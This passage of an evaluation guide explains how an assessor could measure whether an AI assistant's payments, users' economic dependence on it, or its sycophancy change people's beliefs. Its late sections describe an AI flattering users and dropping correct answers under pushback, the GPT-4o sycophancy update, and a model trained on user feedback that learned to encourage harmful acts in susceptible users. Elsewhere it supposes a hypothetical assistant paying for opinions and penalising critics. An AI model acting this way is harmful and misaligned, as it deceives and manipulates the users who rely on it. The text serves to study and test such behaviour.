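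The effect of payment also depends on what the adviser has to do to get it. In *Bribery*, Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2019) had two people compete for a prize, and both could bribe the referee who picked the winner. The bribes distorted the referee's judgement when she could keep only the winner's bribe, but didn't influence her decision when she kept both whoever won. An experiment in an Indian market confirmed the results.

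In the second arrangement the referee still had a reason to feel grateful to whoever had paid her more, but gratitude apparently wasn't enough to change her decision. Her decision changed when she could earn more by picking a particular winner. This experiment measured decisions, not beliefs, so the referee may have known all along who deserved the prize. It helps an assessor work out which payments are likely to distort what people do, but the experiments on timing are more useful for finding out whether payment also distorts what they believe.

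If Tally gives Mara credits only when she recommends voting against the bill, she is like the referee who can keep only the winner's bribe. If she gets the same credits whatever she recommends, there is less reason to worry. But the referee's game ended with her decision, while Mara may expect Tally to take her recommendation into account when it assigns work next month. That expectation would make the payment conditional on what she recommends, even if under the rules she gets the same credits either way.

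### Paying people for their attention

Tally could also give Mara credits for reading the company's notices and not ask her opinion. The payment changes what she reads, and any change in her beliefs comes from the material. Even if every sentence in the notices is true, this could mislead her if Tally pays her to read the company's side and never the unions'.

Showing people unfamiliar material doesn't have a predictable effect. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Levy in which online exposure to news from the other political side reduced affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards political opponents. They also cite a 2018 study by Bail and others in which exposure to opposing views on Twitter hardened people's existing views. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because hostility and opinions are different. Still, an assessor can't assume that a month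 of paid reading would move users towards the company.

In the debating competitions, hearing an hour of argument from both sides seems to have reduced debaters' political bias. Before the debates, they were 4.6 points more likely to believe a fact if it suited their own politics. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Their bias toward the side they had to defend hardly changed. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the two biases responded differently because the debate kept reinforcing the assigned side, while many debaters were arguing against their own politics. There was no comparison group that skipped the debate, so other explanations are possible.

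This would matter for a product that pays people both to read and to write. If Tally gave Mara a balanced set of articles about the bill and then paid her to write a post against it, the articles might do very little to offset the effect of writing the post.

### When money leaves beliefs alone

People don't automatically believe whatever they would gain from believing. In January 2020, Barron, Becker and Huck surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,863 people in the US for *Motivated political reasoning* (2025), using a preregistered design. Participants answered factual questions about six contentious subjects, including migration, abortion and animal welfare, and could give money to charities working on those subjects.

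One group saw the donation decision on the same screen as the questions about values and facts. These participants had a reason to decide that the charity's cause wasn't so serious, because then they could keep the money without feeling guilty. A comparison group didn't know about the donation decision until after they had answered the questions. A third group knew that another participant would see their answers before deciding whether to donate, so they had a reason to state beliefs that might persuade that person.

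Neither incentive changed the answers, but asking people about their moral values first did. It moved people on the left and right towards the average beliefs of their own political camp. Barron and colleagues conclude that deeply held values influence beliefs more than money does. They also cite several other experiments in which people would have earned more if a particular claim was true, but updated their beliefs about it without noticeable bias.

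These results can be reconciled with the others because the survey didn't require people to do anything that might have changed their minds. They could save or direct some money by holding a convenient belief, but they didn't write an argument for it. Barron and colleagues make a similar point about the group trying to influence somebody else, since those participants could pass on their answers but not their reasons. By contrast, the debaters spent 15 minutes preparing a case, and the advisers evaluated two investments knowing which one paid. It may be this kind of work that changes beliefs, with money mattering mostly because it gets people to do that work in favor of one side.

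Self-image probably also plays a part. An adviser who takes a commission for a bad recommendation can avoid feeling shabby by convincing herself that the recommendation was good. Someone who keeps a few dollars they could have given to charity has much less to justify. Barron and colleagues review experiments on whether people distort their beliefs to excuse selfish behaviour, and describe the results as mixed.

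But the null result may also be partly due to sample size. The groups that did and didn't expect the donation decision had 377 and 385 people. On a single question, groups of that size have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. If each side in the debates moved by half the gap, the effect there was only 0.13 standard deviations. Combining all six subjects makes the test more sensitive, so the sample size isn't a reason to dismiss the finding, but the finding doesn't show that the effect of money is exactly zero.

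The explanation based on work fits most of this evidence, but no single experiment here tested it directly. A direct test would use the same people, topic and payment, but pay some participants to argue and others merely to agree.

### When an AI system does the paying

An AI agent could hire people online for small jobs, a company could reward people for using its chatbot, or an AI company could pay video creators to promote its views on regulation. The experiments on payment involved human employers, experimenters or competitors, so it is still unknown whether money from an AI system would change beliefs more or less than the same money from a person.

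Most jobs an agent might hand out, such as photographing a shop front or collecting a parcel, don't involve an opinion, so an assessor should concentrate on jobs that involve posting, reviewing, recommending or arguing. The worker may not know who is behind the agent or what they want. This reduces the demand effect, since it is hard to please a client whose wishes you don't know, but it also means the worker can't make allowances for the client's interests when reading the instructions.

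A reward for using a chatbot pays people for their attention. The effect on their beliefs depends on what the chatbot tells them and whether they keep using it after the reward ends. The assessor could give a random half of new users rewards for a month, then compare the two groups' beliefs several months later. If the rewarded users had moved towards the company's view, the assessor would then check how often the chatbot had brought up the subject and what it had said.

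Paid creators are a more complicated case because the payment could change the beliefs of both the creator and the audience. Creators may come to believe a position by arguing for it, while the audience hears it from someone they already trust, perhaps without knowing about the payment. Creators who accept an AI company's offer may have liked the company already, so the assessor should use a lottery to choose among creators willing to take the work, then compare those who got it with those who didn't.

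An AI payer might also set a different price for each person and grade every post as it came in, which the experimenters didn't do. Suppose Tally's developers train it to get posts that readers share. If angry posts against the bill get shared more, it might start paying more for them. Users would soon learn what earns credits, even though nobody at the company had written a rule about it. Payment would then depend on opinion, which is the arrangement that distorted the referee's decisions.

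The assessor can test this without asking anyone what they believe. They could write 200 pairs of posts, with one post in each pair for the bill and one of equal length and quality against it, and submit them through test accounts. If Tally pays an average of $1.10 for posts against the bill and 80 cents for posts in favour, it is paying for opinions, regardless of its terms of service.

### A test of Tally's credits

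The previous section compared users who wrote paid posts against the bill with users who wrote about school meals for the same credits. That comparison shows whether the paid posts change beliefs, but it can't separate the effect of arguing from the effects of other things Tally might pay for. To separate them, the assessor needs more groups, each offered a different task. Each task should take about ten minutes and earn the same credits, and a lottery should decide which one Tally offers each user.

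| What Tally offers credits for | What the assessor learns |
|---|---|
| Writing a post about school meals | How beliefs move when users earn credits for something unrelated |
| Publishing a ready-made sentence against the bill | Whether stating the view is enough to change beliefs |
| Writing a post against the bill in their own words | Whether arguing does more than stating |
| Reading the company's notices about the bill | What the company's material does by itself |
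| Recommending a vote against the bill, with users told this before they read a balanced file | Compared with the next group, whether the payment affects how they read the evidence |
| Recommending a vote against the bill, with users told this only after they have read the file | How much they change their recommendation once they know what pays |

The two recommendation groups read the same file and can earn the same credits, and differ only in when they learn about the condition. If both groups recommend voting against the bill, but only the users who knew about the condition before reading come to believe the bill would hurt workers, the credits have probably influenced how those users read the file. If both groups recommend against the bill and neither believes it would hurt workers, Tally's credits have changed what users recommend without changing what they believe.

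The assessor can also test whether the size of the payment matters. Tally could offer everyone "at least 50 cents" for a post, then hold a second lottery among those who accept to decide whether they get 50 cents or $10. Tally would tell them the amount before they start writing. Everyone in both groups would have agreed to write for the smaller amount, so any difference between the groups must come from the money or from chance. If Tally instead offered some users 50 cents and others $10 from the start, more people would accept the larger offer, including some who strongly support the bill, and the two groups of writers would not be comparable. Based on Festinger and Carlsmith's result, the assessor would expect a larger shift in the 50-cent group.

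The results from the debaters are a reasonable starting point for choosing the number of participants. If writing moves people by 3.5 points and individual shifts have a standard deviation of 22 points, the formula from the previous section gives about 620 people in each group. But the design has four main comparisons, and testing each at the 5% level would leave up to a one-in-five chance of at least one false positive. Dividing the 5% between the four comparisons raises the number to about 880 people per group, or nearly 5,300 altogether. An assessor who can't recruit that many could choose in advance the comparison between arguing and school meals as the main one and treat the others as exploratory.

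A cheaper first check, borrowed from the debating competitions, would be for an outside assessor to pay some users to write against the bill and others to write in favour of it. If each side moves by 3.5 points, the gap between them will be 7 points, which 155 people in each group are enough to detect. This wouldn't show which side had moved, or whether the credits had anything to do with it. But if well-run groups of this size showed no sign of a gap, the cost of the larger study would be hard to justify.

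The main measurement should be the polling firm's disguised survey from the previous section, conducted with accuracy payments some weeks after the credits stop. Different users should get different factual questions, so that the results don't depend on any single question. The assessor could also add a choice that costs users something, such as dividing $10 between a charity that helps platform workers campaign for the bill and an unrelated one. The debaters' donations moved much less than their factual beliefs, so unchanged donations wouldn't show that users' beliefs had stayed the same.

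If the users who wrote against the bill agree with the company when they answer inside Tally but not when the polling firm asks, they are probably giving Tally the answers they think are expected. The shift may also have worn off before the firm asked, so the firm should survey a random part of each group in the same week as the task. If the firm finds the shift that week and again weeks later, writing the posts has probably changed what those users believe. The assessor should then send them a balanced account of the bill and explain the purpose of the study, since the experiment will have changed some of their minds about a real law.

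## Assessing economic dependence on an AI system or its operator

If Tally stopped paying Mara to write posts, she would still depend on it for translation and data entry jobs. Those jobs have nothing to do with her opinions, but an assessor still has to work out whether needing them could change what she believes.

Besides attention, gratitude and fear, a fourth possible explanation is that the company influences which facts about the bill reach Mara, since Tally also answers her questions and summarises the news. The four explanations lead to different predictions.

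| Explanation | What the assessor should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Attention and learning | Users know more about the industry, and their views stay changed after the work ends |
| Gratitude | Users think better of the company, especially if they believe it chose to help them |
| Fear | Users sound friendlier to the company when it can see their answers than when it can't |
| Control of information | The shift shrinks when users get their news elsewhere but keep the same work |

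The studies below come from share trading, government benefits and ordinary jobs, not from AI.

### A small stake in the stock market

In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) gave people a financial stake, with no provider who wanted something from them. About six weeks before Israel's election in March 2015, they recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters and randomly chose 1,036 to receive assets, or vouchers to buy them, worth $50 or $100. The assets followed the prices of real shares and indices, nearly all of them Israeli or Palestinian. Each week, for up to seven weeks, participants could trade a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they didn't enter a decision. The researchers sent them no political messages.

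Of the people offered assets, 30.9% voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart the peace process, compared with 24.8% of the control group. Right-wing parties got 31.2% of the vote among people offered assets and 35.8% in the control group. The sample contained too many centrist voters. When Jha and Shayo reweighted it to match the electorate, the increase for the left was 4.3 points. These figures include the people who turned the assets down.

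The votes are self-reported, but participants had little reason to tailor their answers to please the researchers. The political questions came in separate surveys, which were among 110 surveys the company sent to its panel over those two months. When the researchers asked participants what could be learned from the trading study, one person mentioned the elections and seven mentioned politics in some other way.

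To test whether the effect arose because people voted for whatever would raise the value of their shares, Jha and Shayo cashed out a third of the treatment group just before the election, so that these people no longer gained if the market rose. The effect on their votes was about twice as large as on the votes of people who still held assets. On a scale where a right-wing vote counts as 0, a centrist vote as 0.5 and a left-wing vote as 1, the shift was 0.077 for people who had been cashed out and 0.038 for those who still held assets.

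The sums were also too small to make self-interest a plausible explanation. In the weeks before the election, a 1% rise in the right's predicted vote share was associated with a fall of about 1.6% in the price of the Israeli shares. For someone holding $100 of these shares, changing the national result by that much would have been worth about $1.60, and a single vote could not have changed it that much.

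Learning fits the results better. The treatment group followed more financial news and knew more about the stock market's performance than the control group, but knew no more about politics. They became more willing to make specific concessions for peace, such as dividing Jerusalem. They also tended to expect a peace agreement to help Israel's economy more, most clearly among those who hadn't traded shares recently, but they didn't expect to gain more themselves. Changes in how much people cared about the economy, and in what they thought peace would do for it, accounted for only about 30% of the increase in support for peace initiatives.

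A year later, the researchers asked 943 of the participants how they would vote if there were an election that day. The treatment group was still 4.9 points more likely to choose the left. This result measures only voting intentions, and 30% of the original sample is missing. The difference in support for concessions was still in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

The experiment shows that a financial stake can lead to political changes that outlast the stake. It provides much less evidence about dependence. The larger portfolio was worth little more than a day's average pay, and nobody relied on it for living expenses. The researchers took no side in the election and couldn't punish anyone for how they voted. Jha and Shayo also caution that larger stakes might well create the direct self-interest that they didn't find.

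Attention doesn't necessarily benefit the provider either. Trading shares made people think about the national economy. Working through Tally might make Mara think about her hourly pay, and she could end up supporting the bill more than before.

### Benefits and gratitude

Better evidence about payments that people live on comes from PANES, a cash programme that Uruguay's new left-wing government ran from 2005 to 2007. It paid nearly a tenth of the country's households about $70 a month, more than half of what the average applicant household had reported earning. Most also received a card for buying food.

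The government calculated a score for each applicant household from characteristics such as education and housing, and accepted those below a cut-off. Households just below the cut-off were similar to those just above it, except that they received the money. In *Government Transfers and Political Support*, Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2009) compared 1,942 households close to the cut-off. They used answers to a question about whether the current government was worse than the previous one, the same or better, scored 0, a half and 1. Receiving the benefit raised support by 11 to 14 percentage points (11 to 13 in the version published in 2011). In early 2008, a few months after the programme ended, the difference was still 8 to 12 points.

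Fear of losing the money probably doesn't explain that second result. The programme that had replaced PANES by then covered about 55% of households on both sides of the old cut-off, so former recipients had little more to lose than the others. Some former recipients still had the food card. When Manacorda and colleagues left those households out, the difference was 7.9 points. The interviewers were university students, who didn't mention the programme until after the political questions.

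Gratitude could explain why support lasted, but so could a reasonable guess about the future. People don't know how much a government cares about households like theirs, and they can learn something about it from what they receive. In the model that Manacorda and colleagues use, the benefit a household expects next is a weighted average of what it expected at the start and what it has received since:

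expected benefit = (k × first expectation + total received) ÷ (k + number of periods)

Here k is the weight of the first expectation relative to one period of experience. Suppose two households each expected $20 a month and k is 0.5. In the first period, one gets $90 and the other gets nothing, so they now expect about $67 and $7. In the second period, both get $67, and their expectations become about $67 and $31. The households now receive the same amount, but the one that got money earlier still has reason to expect more from this government.

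The researchers say they can't fully separate this kind of learning from gratitude, but either one would change what people think of the provider. Recipients also had a much better opinion of the programme itself than other households did (84% against 58%) and were less likely to think that it had gone to the wrong people. Mara could similarly conclude, perhaps correctly, that Tally's company treats people like her well, but that would tell her very little about whether the bill would hurt workers. An assessor should measure her beliefs about the company and the bill separately, because her approval of the company could rise a lot without affecting her view of the bill.

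Benefits don't always win support for the government that provides them. *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* used the random rollout of Progresa, Mexico's cash programme, and found that early enrolment raised turnout and the governing party's vote share in the 2000 presidential election. The opposition's share didn't fall, which suggested that the money had brought supporters out to vote without converting anyone. But in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) corrected the data, improved the statistical methods and found no effect on support for incumbents. They also found none in their own very large randomised experiment on another policy.

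*Do anti-poverty policies sway voters?* (Araújo, 2021) pooled 35 estimates from ten randomised and cut-off studies of cash programmes in six countries and found a positive effect overall. The estimates tended to be larger in unpublished work and in non-randomised studies, which is a reason to expect smaller effects elsewhere than Uruguay's 11 to 14 points.

These results may differ because of who gets the credit. Imai and colleagues chose policies that all the major parties had backed and that gave politicians no say over who benefited. PANES was the new government's flagship program. It was heavily publicized, and applicants couldn't see its selection rules. The studies also differed in country, method and outcome, so credit may not be the real reason. If it is, Mara would feel more grateful for a message that Tally had picked her for a job than for one that she was next in the queue, which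 an assessor can easily test.

### Fear of losing work

Employers are the closest comparison to a company that provides income and also has political views. The political scientist Hertel-Fernandez surveyed American employees in April 2015 and described the results in The American Prospect (2015). About one in four had heard from their managers about voting, candidates or political issues. Many of these messages only encouraged people to vote, but 7% of all those surveyed had received messages that made them uncomfortable or that threatened consequences such as job losses or reduced hours.

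The threats seem to affect at least what people do. In *American Employers as Political Machines* (2017; abstract reprinted by Election Law Blog), Hertel-Fernandez found that employers' requests made workers much more likely to report taking part in politics, especially when the requests came with warnings of job loss. In *Politics at Work*, he writes that workers who feared for their jobs were among the most likely to respond. Nearly three in ten employees worried about political retaliation, and 16% said it had happened to someone at their workplace.

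These are surveys, and employers didn't choose at random whom to threaten. A company that expects its staff to cooperate may send more messages. People may also be poor judges of what influenced them. According to a report by the electrical workers' union IBEW Local 3, 15% of workers said that their company's message had made them more likely to vote for its favoured candidate. Hertel-Fernandez warned that such answers aren't definitive evidence that the messages had an effect.

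Even if the messages did change behaviour, they may not have changed beliefs. When an Ohio coal company held a rally for the presidential candidate Mitt Romney in 2012, some miners attended without pay because they were afraid of losing their jobs, though managers later said that attendance was not required. Those miners could still have voted for the other candidate.

Fear may change other people's beliefs more than the frightened person's own. If Mara and everyone else who depends on Tally keep quiet about the bill, new users will hear mostly from people who oppose it, and may reasonably infer that platform workers dislike it. An assessor who surveys only the frightened users would miss this effect.

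### When the provider also supplies the information

Employers have also tried to shape what workers know. The Prosperity 101 curriculum, which its promoters pitched to conservative activists in 2010, encouraged companies to run reading groups and short courses for their staff. According to the materials, taxes and regulation reduce profits and therefore jobs. Workers taking such a course have a stake in the issue, may have reason to be afraid, and are given one-sided readings, so a change in their beliefs wouldn't show which of these factors had mattered.

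Such a message can also be true. Hertel-Fernandez interviewed managers at a renewable energy company that had asked its workers to lobby for a wind-power tax credit and warned that sales would drop without it. The workers had a legitimate interest in knowing that. An assessor would need to find out whether they could easily hear the other side, and whether those who didn't write to Congress faced any consequences.

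Employers can already see which workers open a political email and which then contact a legislator. One manager told Hertel-Fernandez that his firm kept a list of its most active "champions" and invited them to become political ambassadors. An assistant like Tally, which finds Mara work, could collect far more information, including what she asks about the bill and which answers she doubts. If it also selects the jobs she is offered, it has the information to identify critics and the means to penalise them, even if nobody at the company intends to use it that way.

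### Workers, publishers, shareholders and researchers

Many people who depend on AI companies will never use a product like Tally. A data labeller may get most of her work from one company. A publisher may license its archive to an AI developer and rely on the developer's chatbot to send readers. An employee may hold most of his savings in his company's shares. His situation is the most similar to that of Jha and Shayo's participants, but he has far more at stake, and his colleagues and managers are likely to discuss the company's prospects with him every day.

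Researchers are a harder case because other people use their conclusions as evidence. Suppose academics who receive grants or free model access from an AI company publish more favorable findings about its products. The company may have picked people who already liked its work. The academics may have chosen tests that the products were likely to pass, or left disappointing results unpublished. Or they may have interpreted mixed results as good. Only the last explanation requires the company's support to have changed how anyone weighed the evidence, but all of them would mislead a reader.

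If the company scores grant applications and funds everything above a cut-off, an assessor could borrow the method from Uruguay and compare applicants who just succeeded with those who just missed out. To check for selective publication, the assessor would record what each applicant planned to study and see which results were published. To check for biased interpretation, the assessor could ask reviewers who don't know who paid for each study to write their own conclusions from the data tables alone. If the funded authors are consistently more positive than the reviewers, and the unfunded authors aren't, the funding has probably affected how the funded authors interpreted their results.

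### If people lose their economic leverage

A broader argument, often called gradual disempowerment, is about what happens if almost everyone loses economic leverage, not only the people who rely on a particular company. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies need staff and customers, so ordinary people can push back by striking or quitting. If AI systems did most of the work, governments and companies could do without people's cooperation and would have less reason to listen to them. People would then depend on these institutions for income but could no longer pressure them.

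*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists political and economic disempowerment and overdependence among systemic risks, which can emerge even if no single AI system behaves badly. Economic dependence could grow without anyone planning it, for example if each company replaced workers simply because its competitors did. Beliefs matter here because people who want to resist have to notice what is happening and agree that it is a problem, which is harder if their income and news both come from the organisations that gain from it.

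One reply is that people could still vote. Pensioners mostly can't strike, but they often do well politically. According to Manacorda and colleagues, in 2002 Uruguay spent 65% of its social budget on pensions for the elderly. Only 8% of people aged 65 or over were poor, compared with nearly half of children under five, who can't vote. On this view, losing economic leverage needn't be disastrous as long as elections still work.

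The comparison isn't fully reassuring, because pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect to need pensions themselves, so it can't show how a government would treat its voters if most of its revenue came from a handful of AI companies. People could also keep some leverage by owning shares in those companies, or by switching between them if there were enough competition. And AI may leave far more work for people than the argument assumes.

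The disagreement is mainly about whether political rights remain effective once the people who hold them are no longer economically necessary. The studies here can't settle that, and the closest evidence concerns a much smaller change. Hertel-Fernandez argues that American workers have lost bargaining power over recent decades and that this has made it harder for them to refuse their employers' political requests.

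### Rating how dependent someone is

An assessor can start with five facts about a user's situation. The cut-offs in this table are judgements, not research findings, so the assessor should adjust them to the local job market before looking at any results. Mara's details are invented.

| Question | Lower concern | Higher concern | Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of income comes through the system? | Under 10% | Over 30% | About 33% |
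| What would it cost to switch, and how long would it take? | Savings cover the loss | Savings run out first | $1,000 over ten weeks, with $600 saved |
| How many real alternatives are there? | Three or more | None or one | One |
| Who can cut off access? | A person has to approve it, with a quick appeal | The system or operator can do it alone | Tally can suspend her at once, and an appeal takes three weeks |
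| Do benefits vary with opinions? | Tests find no difference, and users don't expect one | Tests find a difference, or users believe there is one | Not tested, but she suspects it |

Mara earns about $185 a week through Tally. Only one other platform is accepting translators, and she would earn about $85 a week there during the ten weeks it would take to build up a rating. Switching would therefore cost her about $100 a week for ten weeks, and her savings would run out after six. Several other platforms have no work in her language, so counting them as alternatives would understate her dependence on Tally.

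Averaging the five answers would be a mistake because they measure different things. The first three show how badly losing access would hurt Mara, the fourth whether Tally's company could cut her off, and the fifth whether her opinions affect the risk. Someone who earns all her income from a provider that can't dismiss her for her views may be safer from political pressure than someone who earns a fifth of it from a provider that can. The rating shows that Mara is highly dependent and that the company could use that, but not that it has done so or that her beliefs have changed.

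To answer the fifth question, the assessor needs to run a test, which could use 50 pairs of accounts, with the same skills and ratings within each pair. One account in each pair tells Tally that it supports the bill, and the other says that it opposes it. If the supporters are offered an average of 17 jobs a month and the opponents 20, and the gap is too large to be chance, Tally is penalising supporters.

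The assessor should also have the outside polling firm ask real users what they think happens to critics. Users may keep quiet because they wrongly believe the company penalizes criticism. A penalty that nobody has noticed can't frighten anyone, although it still costs people money.

### Finding out what the dependence does

To learn whether depending on Tally changes beliefs, the assessor needs people who are alike except that some of them get the work. Suppose Tally accepts translators who score at least 70 on an entry test. Applicants who score 69 and 71 probably have similar abilities and similar politics. If the polling firm finds six months later that those who got in are less favourable to the bill than those who didn't, the work or something that came with it has probably changed their minds. The comparison fails if applicants can retake the test until they pass, because those who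 got in would be more determined. It also covers only applicants near the cut-off, so it needs a large pool of applicants.

This would give the total effect. Three smaller experiments among existing users could help to explain it, with a lottery choosing who gets each change:

- Tally guarantees some users that it won't offer them less work for the next six months. If they then criticise the company more in the app, but give the polling firm the same answers as everyone else, fear had been keeping them quiet without changing their beliefs.
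- An outside organisation sends some users a balanced weekly summary of news about the bill. If their views move away from the company's while their work stays the same, what Tally had been telling them, or leaving out, was probably part of the cause.
- Tally truthfully explains to some users that it allocates jobs automatically by rating. If they become less warm towards the company and less inclined to share its view of the bill, gratitude had probably played a part.

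None of these methods is perfect. A guarantee of work may make people grateful as well as less afraid, so the assessor should also ask how they feel about the company. Users may also not believe the guarantee, in which case a null result is weak evidence that fear has no effect. The assessor can check this by asking them what they think would happen to their work if they campaigned for the bill.

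## Testing an AI system for sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user where the evidence doesn't warrant it. Tally may have done this when Mara complained about paperwork. An assessor can test for sycophancy without recruiting users, because it shows in the system's replies. A separate experiment is needed to find out whether those replies change what people believe.

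### How training can reward agreement

Developers first train a model to predict text, then usually train it on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the first model to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to pick replies that match the user's views, the preference model learns to score agreement highly and the first model learns to agree with users.

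At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for evidence of each step in the models of the time. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and estimated how much each feature influenced people's choices:

probability of preferring reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

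Here s is the total weight of the features that A has more of, minus the total weight of those that B has more of. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. People also preferred truthful replies, other things being equal.

A preference this small can still have a large effect. Suppose agreement has a weight of 0.24, so that people choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time when two replies are otherwise equal. The preference model then gives the agreeing reply a slightly higher score, and an assistant trained hard enough to maximise that score will agree every time.

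Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing reply that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison was lopsided, because the researchers had picked each endorsing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no explanation. When the corrections explained the mistake, the model usually scored them higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsing reply higher 45% of the time.

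The evidence on the last step is mixed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but others decreased when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent in models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. That training includes example answers as well as human preferences, so approval may be only part of the cause.

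### Training on users' feedback

Companies can also train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with simulated users. In each round, they had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to these users, then trained it on the users' ratings.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by their background descriptions, which portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

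Standard sycophancy benchmarks didn't detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the benchmarks contained nothing that would identify a susceptible user. An assessor who tests Tally only with questions that reveal nothing about the user could miss the same behavior.

The users were language models, and most conversations had only one or two turns, so the experiment can't show how often targeted manipulation happens in real products. It does show that a developer can produce such manipulation without asking for it.

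### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

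The model's results on fixed sets of test prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' positive response. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and the A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the training now rewarded.

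OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B test results looked good.

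This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that removes the changes one at a time. The ratings probably contributed, but outsiders can't tell from it how much.

### The same question with opposite stated views

The simplest test is to show the system the same text several times and change only what the user says about it. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and maths solutions. The assistants were more positive about the same text when users said they liked it and more negative when users said they disliked it.

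For Tally, the assessor could submit questions about the bill from one account that supports it, one that opposes it and one that gives no opinion. Graders who don't know which account received each reply would rate the replies from 0 (strongly for the bill) to 100 (strongly against). If replies to the supporter average 50 and replies to the opponent average 70, the 20-point gap measures how far Tally adapts its position to the user. If replies to the neutral account average 60, Tally may also lean towards the company's view, though the assessor would have to check whether the evidence justifies that position.

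A system that gives both sides 70 would show no sycophancy on this test, but it could still be pushing the company's position. The assessor therefore needs to report the gap and the average separately.

### Pushback after a correct answer

In the next test, the user objects after the system answers a question. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, keeps only conversations in which the first answer is correct, then has the user challenge it with a false claim. This prevents researchers from mistaking a lack of knowledge for sycophancy.

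A flip rate is the share of challenged answers that the system changes:

flip rate = answers changed after an objection ÷ answers challenged

The assessor needs to calculate how often the AI system changes its answer separately for right and wrong first answers. Suppose an AI system called Tally answers 200 factual questions about platform work and gets 160 right. When Tally is right, the user insists on a false answer without giving a good reason. When it is wrong, the user gives the correct answer and evidence for it. The company then releases an update, and the assessor repeats the test. For simplicity, suppose Tally's first answers are right on the same 160 questions in both tests, and every wrong answer it changes becomes correct.

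| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers dropped (unwarranted) | 24 of 160 (15%) | 4 of 160 (2.5%) |
| Wrong answers corrected (warranted) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Overall flip rate | 54 of 200 (27%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Final answers that are right | 166 of 200 (83%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |

Tally now ignores most valid corrections, and slightly fewer of its final answers are right. The company could still truthfully announce that unwarranted flips had fallen by more than 80%.

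Published sycophancy figures can combine changes towards the right answer with changes away from it. The United Nations University summarises a study of three models in which 58.19% of responses counted as sycophantic, with 43.52% changing towards the right answer and 14.66% changing away from it. Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni separate these changes in their PARROT benchmark by sorting outcomes into eight types, including self-correction and stubborn error.

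It can be reasonable for a system to drop a right answer when a user objects, if it was barely more than 50% sure of that answer. But Yao and colleagues found that when the user names an alternative, most models with further training give up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, which is hard to explain as sensible caution.

Systems also change answers by chance. The assessor should repeat the questions with a neutral follow-up, such as a request for a final answer. If Tally changes 3% of its right answers after the neutral follow-up, the objections account for about 12 of the 15 percentage points in the table.

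Tests should also count a switch to an uncertain answer as its own category. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) has models answer yes, no or uncertain, and checks whether an intervention preserves correct answers or just makes the models noncommittal. If Tally never committed to an answer, its flip rate would fall, but it wouldn't help anyone asking about their rights at work.

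The result also depends heavily on the kind of pressure and the subject. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. It reports that in single-turn tests, the models' reasoning followed the user's error 24.6% of the time when the user expressed conviction and 44.3% when the user invoked authority. On one set of questions about pathology images, the rate was 62.7%. A low flip rate on easy general knowledge would therefore be weak evidence of how Tally handles employment law.

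News coverage in late 2026 gives mixed impressions of how sycophantic current products are. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) describes a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate facts. In TechRadar's *I tried arguing with AI about climate change*, a journalist pressed the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini with false claims and an invented study. All three largely kept to the science, but ChatGPT apologised for being "too defensive" and Gemini told the journalist that his viewpoints were "valid". The trial was informal, but it shows why an assessor should score factual accuracy and tone separately.

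### Repeated false claims over many turns

A system that keeps its answer after one objection may change it after the tenth. In a longer test, the user keeps repeating or escalating a false claim, and the assessor records when the system first stops challenging the claim and how often it changes position.

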